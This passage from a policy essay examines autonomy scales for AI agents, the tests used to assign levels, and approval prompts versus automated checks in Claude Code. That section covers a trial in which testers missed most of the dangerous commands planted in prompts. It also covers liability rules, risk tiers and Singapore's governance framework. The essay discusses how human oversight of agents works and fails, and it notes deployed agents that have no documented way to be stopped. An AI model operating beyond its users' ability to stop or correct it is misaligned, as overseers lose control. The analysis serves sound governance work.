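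A certificate also covers only the agent that the third party tested. Anthropic argues that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomous an agent is in practice, so tests before release can't fully measure its autonomy. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn this off. If they do, a certificate based on the default would be wrong. The third party could certify the highest level that the settings allow, but for many products readers would learn very little from that.

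### Measuring a level by how much help an agent needs

The third party needs some way to measure an agent's level. Inspecting the code is cheap, but it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact. Feng and colleagues therefore sketch an assisted evaluation, in which an agent attempts benchmark tasks while a user, human or AI, stands by to help. The tester picks a success rate, T, and proceeds in rounds:

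1. Run the agent with no help. If it reaches T, it is L5.
2. If it falls short, add the kind of help a user gives at L4, such as approvals and rejections. If it still falls short, add the help typical of L3, and so on down. The user logs each contribution.
3. Once the agent reaches T, use the log from that round to assign its level.

An agent's level is the highest level k at which its success rate s(k), measured with the help typical of that level, is at least the required rate T. Suppose T is 80 percent and, in this invented example, the agent succeeds 55 percent of the time alone (L5), 68 percent with approvals (L4) and 83 percent with consultation (L3). Its level is then L3. If T were 65 percent, it would be L4.

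Now suppose the developer switches to a better model that scores 85 percent alone, and changes nothing else. The product still consults its user at the same points, so the user's role hasn't changed, but its test result is now L5. The test has measured capability, which Feng and colleagues treat as separate from autonomy.

The opposite error would be more dangerous. If the developer kept the original model but set the agent never to ask for advice, only to accept it, the agent would still test at L3 because it would need the same level of help. But most users would have an agent that works alone and fails 45 percent of the time.

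The difficulty arises because Feng and colleagues describe the test's purpose in two ways. They want to measure the involvement "requested by an agent", but their procedure finds the minimum involvement "needed" for success. The procedure also fits badly with their case for L5. To save money, they suggest that testers start at the level they expect and add help if the agent fails, which assumes that more help never lowers an agent's score. Suppose an agent scores 82 percent alone but 76 percent with consultation (again, invented numbers). A tester who started at L3 would see it fail, add more help, and never discover that it passes alone.

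If testers counted only what the agent requests, the product with the better model would stay at L3, but agents can be poor judges of when they need help. In *ProSoftArena*, the option to ask a person for assistance brought little improvement because the agents rarely used it. Counting requests would give such an agent a high level, which describes its behavior correctly but is a bad reason to let it work alone. Success is also hard to keep out of the score. The autonomy test in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) grades agents by how much steering they needed from the user, yet its lowest grade is "Did Not Complete".

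A better reply is to treat the test result as an upper limit. L5 would then mean that the agent can work without its user, and the developer could still deploy it at L3. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) take this approach at ExxonMobil in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They criticize the user-role scale for lacking a way to assess capability, so they first grade what an agent can do, which sets the upper limit, and then lower its permitted level until the risk is acceptable. One of their agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They judge it capable of doing this without step-by-step supervision, but a person still approves consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other data. Another agent can carry out multi-step analysis for oil-field engineers, but it may only advise them. Both cases come from a single company that did its own grading, but they are good evidence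 that an organization can deliberately hold an agent below its capability, as Feng and colleagues' thesis requires.

According to Safin and Balta, a stronger model may make it safe to move a task from L4 to L5, but somebody still has to decide to move it.

The thesis still holds on this reading, but the test is no longer enough for a certificate. An autonomy case must show that an agent operates no higher than its stated level, and a ceiling on its abilities can't show that. Testers would also have to check when the agent actually stops and asks, and whether anyone can turn this behavior off. Later users of the scale have not used the test. Liu and colleagues let the person assessing an agent pick its level from a list. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the autonomy levels of 30 deployed agents from public information, without running experiments.

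### Two agents on both scales

The control scale and the user-role scale can rank two agents in opposite orders. A coding agent that writes its own programs but must ask before it runs any command ranks above the calculator agent on the control scale, but below it on the user-role scale, because the calculator agent runs all day unsupervised.

| | Control scale | User-role scale |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that asks before every command | Fully autonomous agent | L1 to L4, depending on who plans |
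| Unsupervised calculator agent | Tool call | L5 |

The coding agent is at the top of the control scale because its model creates and runs new code. If that code has to stay within predefined constraints, the agent would count as a multi-step agent under Mitchell and colleagues' narrower definition, which is still above the calculator agent. The calculator agent's model only chooses the inputs for a function the developer supplied, but the agent is still L5 if its user can only watch it or switch it off.

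Neither order is a good guide to risk. The calculator agent can do little damage, but it would be in Liu and colleagues' highest risk tier because they assign every L5 agent to it. The coding agent could delete a company's files if its user approved the wrong command. Read literally, a ban on the top level of the control scale would cover the coding agent but not the calculator agent, while a ban on L5 would do the reverse.

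## What happened when levels met deployed agents and proposed rules

In February 2026, Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, published the 2025 AI Agent Index, which applies the user-role scale to 30 products. They worked from documentation, websites and demos available at the end of 2025. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments. The levels therefore depend on how companies describe their own products.

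### Thirty products on the user-role scale

| Type of product | Level | What the user typically does |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | L1 to L3 | Sends a request, waits for one set of actions, then sends another |
| Browser agents | L4 to L5 | Sets a task and has little chance to intervene before it ends |
| Enterprise agents, during design | L1 to L2 | Chooses triggers, actions and limits, sometimes with AI help |
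| Enterprise agents, once deployed | L3 to L5 | Often nothing, because an event such as a new email starts the agent |

Enterprise agents have two rows because a business first builds them on a platform, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, and then leaves them running.

A single product can also span several levels. An assistant's ordinary chat may be at L1 while its "deep research" mode is at L3 to L5. Staufer and colleagues describe ChatGPT's interface as ranging from L1, for answering questions, to L4, for acting on websites. They warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the chat.

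Rules and autonomy certificates that give a product one level are awkward to apply when the product can operate at several. If the highest level counts, an assistant that people mostly use to answer questions is in the same class as one that mostly makes purchases. SAE avoids this problem in cars by grading whichever feature is engaged. But a driver switches on a motorway system deliberately, while a chat assistant's user may change its level just by typing a slightly different request.

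It is often unclear whose role sets the level of a deployed enterprise agent. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues put it at L1 to L3 while someone configures an agent, and at L5 when a change in the company's data triggers the agent automatically. The person who configured it may not be watching at the time, and a customer who receives its email never agreed to supervise it. The group also found no documented way to stop Breeze or three other products that act autonomously. If they really can't be stopped, those products exceed the highest level of the scale, since even an L5 user has an off-switch.

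A high autonomy level is little indication of how carefully a developer has tested an agent. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the products have frontier levels of autonomy, but only four of those have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

### How users change an agent's level

Public documents can show which levels a product allows, but not which ones people use. Anthropic's February 2026 usage study has some evidence for Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without waiting for permission, in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

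A user who approves every action is at L1, but a user who turns on auto-approval is hard to place. L3 probably fits best, because Claude Code stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. L4 doesn't fit because the user's job there is to approve actions, and L5 doesn't fit because the user can still interrupt and correct the agent.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among new users to around 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

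That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". About 91 percent of their turns still run without an interruption. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. It also notes that software work is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the results before releasing them.

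Anthropic found that people supervised complex tasks less than simple ones on its public API, which other companies use to run their own agents. People had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls (single uses of a tool) for the simplest tasks, but in 67 percent for highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds.

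Anthropic holds that the model, the user and the product jointly produce an agent's autonomy. It therefore argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. An approval requirement would slow down a product Anthropic sells, and the February study did not measure how often approvals catch a dangerous action.

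### What approval prompts catch

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described a trial with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while an automated check blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

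The testers stopped only six commands that the automated check would have let through, so the two together would have caught 943 and missed 110.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. The 13.6 percent may therefore be too low for engineers working on their own systems. The decline over a session is suggestive, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

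Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the trial in the announcement that made the automated check the default for new sessions on several paid plans. In the same announcement, it promoted the extra work that customers get done when nobody has to approve each step.

In ordinary use, people approved 97 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented, though plans come up less often and are easier to judge than single commands. These rejections are evidence that people pay attention, but they don't show that people would spot a danger, because someone who rejects a plan may just prefer another design.

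The new default moved Claude Code up the user-role scale without changing the model. A user who used to approve each command, at L1, is now notified mainly when the check has blocked something, which is close to L4. If the trial is roughly right, the product became safer against this kind of command as its level rose, and a rule that treats lower levels as safer would have discouraged the change. However, the trial doesn't show that people are useless as approvers when they see only a few important requests, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

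### Liability that shifts with the level

Levels might still help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels for this purpose. The levels draw on the scales of Morris and Mitchell and also account for how much of the outside world an agent can reach.

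The argument starts from negligence law, under which people are liable if they fail to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. What counts as reasonable depends on what they could control. Users control less as an agent's level rises, so more responsibility should move to developers. Interface would leave liability mostly with users at levels 1 to 3 and shift it away from them at levels 4 and 5, although in its summary the shift begins at level 3. Level 5 might justify strict liability, which would make developers liable however careful they had been. Developers would then have a reason to build in controls, such as approval for payments, that keep an agent at level 3 or 4.

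The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which Interface takes as its model, has a single yes-or-no threshold, the "self-driving test", although Interface says the Act relies on levels of autonomy. A vehicle passes if it has a feature that is meant to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally in particular locations and circumstances. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorization must identify the feature, how to engage it and where it may operate.

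While such a feature is engaged, a person who is in a position to take control but isn't driving becomes the "user-in-charge". The Act protects that person from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. The protection ends if the vehicle signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out. It doesn't cover someone who tampers with the vehicle to use the feature where it isn't authorized. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* adds that every authorized vehicle must have a registered entity responsible for how it drives. These sections cover criminal offenses; a separate 2018 act covers compensation. They did not take effect when the Act passed, and Interface concedes that there was little evidence of how well the scheme works.

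The Act therefore sets a narrower precedent than liability by level. It shifts responsibility when a person engages a particular feature that the government has authorized for stated conditions, and it defines when the person must take over again. Interface acknowledges that agents have no comparable authorization and that their levels are hard to measure. An autonomy certificate would provide part of what is missing because it applies to one agent in one environment.

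Interface also recognizes a moral hazard. If less control always meant less liability, people might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents and leave developers to pay for the damage. Interface therefore wants users to keep some responsibility for choosing and overseeing an agent.

Anthropic's findings make this problem worse, because users can raise the level themselves. Suppose a traveler turns off approvals and the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket to the wrong city. If liability strictly followed the level, the developer would bear the loss for a setting the traveler chose. Developers could also exploit the rule by adding approval prompts to keep the agent at a low level and its user liable. Yet the testers in Anthropic's trial missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands in such prompts. A court could avoid both results by applying Interface's underlying principle and asking who could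 realistically have prevented the harm. The level would then be only one piece of evidence.

### Risk tiers and agent profiles

Companies can use levels to decide how much scrutiny an agent needs before they deploy it. Liu and colleagues assign L1 and L2 to a low-risk tier, L3 and L4 to a medium-risk tier, and L5 to a high-risk tier. They then score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether people can undo its actions and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, whatever its level. In one of their examples, a decision-support tool that mostly gives advice is at L1 or L2 but belongs in the high-risk tier because it may handle regulated medical or financial data.

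The level has very little effect on an agent's tier in this scheme. Liu and colleagues score seven typical kinds of agent, and each would stay in its current tier if both the L1 to L5 level and the separate autonomy dimension were removed. The two kinds at L5, for instance, already score 3 on another dimension. The scores are only illustrations, and one looks wrong. Agents that make purchases and payments get the lowest score for authority to act, which the rubric reserves for read-only or advisory systems. If they can complete transactions on their own, they should score 3 and move from the medium tier to the top one.

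Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give a more general reason why one level is not enough. They describe an agent by four properties:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, in six grades adapted from SAE's driving levels.
- Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people.
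- Goal complexity runs from one simple goal to goals that the agent generates for itself.
- Generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

Together the four grades make up an "agentic profile". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile the Go-playing program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's driverless cars. A Go program and a driverless car can both operate without supervision, but only the car can hit a pedestrian. That difference would appear in their efficacy grades, not in a level of autonomy.

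Anthropic's usage study supports this separation by suggesting that an agent's autonomy is a poor proxy for its risk. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of nearly a million tool calls on a scale of 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings for similar actions. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records on request scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The ratings are a model's rough judgments, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

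Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue for keeping levels of autonomy because, without them, rules would hold very different agents to the same standard, burdening some needlessly and leaving others with too little oversight. They also reject full autonomy as a goal unless an agent's efficacy is contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

Their efficacy grades fit today's agents badly, though. They distinguish simulated environments, "mediated" ones where the agent affects the world only through people, and physical ones where it handles tangible objects. An agent that deletes a company's live database or pays for a flight fits none of these categories. Profiles are also harder to write into law than levels. Three of the properties have six grades each, which gives 216 combinations even without counting generality. Regulators would have to group these into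 a few classes and, like Liu and colleagues, decide which property should count most.

### What Singapore's framework grades

Singapore's government grades autonomy but bases little on the grade. Its minister for digital development launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance to organizations. The version from May 2026, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), cites Feng, McDonald and Zhang for four degrees of human involvement:

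1. The agent proposes and the human operates, approving every action.
2. The agent and the human collaborate, with approval at significant steps.
3. The agent operates and the human approves only critical steps or deals with failures.
4. The agent operates and the human observes.

The framework's four degrees omit the consultant role, L3 on the user-role scale. IMDA, the agency that wrote the framework, treats autonomy as one of several factors that affect how likely something is to go wrong, and does not use the four degrees to sort agents into legal classes. How bad the result would be depends on other factors, including whether people can reverse the agent's actions. This part of the framework also defines autonomy differently, as whether an agent must follow a set procedure or can plan its own workflow. That definition is closer to Mitchell and colleagues' control scale.

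IMDA also separates autonomy from "action-space", which is what an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. For example, one coding agent might read every file without approval but be unable to change any, while another can change files but needs approval at each step. The first has more autonomy, and the second has a larger action-space.

In the framework, IMDA largely agrees with Anthropic about approvals. It considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale and recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also tells organizations to check whether approvers are still paying attention, for instance by monitoring how often they overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. These checks could reveal the kind of inattention Anthropic found in its testers.

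The framework includes accounts from companies that have their own scales. The drug company MSD uses five levels of agency that combine permissions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at lower levels get a light review, while those at higher levels need more scrutiny and technical controls.

Dayos, an automation company, assesses risk before setting an agent's autonomy. It scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent without an engineer's involvement, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The remaining 10 percent, including security changes, are off-limits to the agent. The oil-field agent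 that Zheng and colleagues describe may only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is underground.

Dayos reports no error rates, so readers can't tell from its account whether it set the boundaries in the right places. But its approach avoids the Defense Science Board's objection, because Dayos grades each type of request instead of giving the whole agent a single level.
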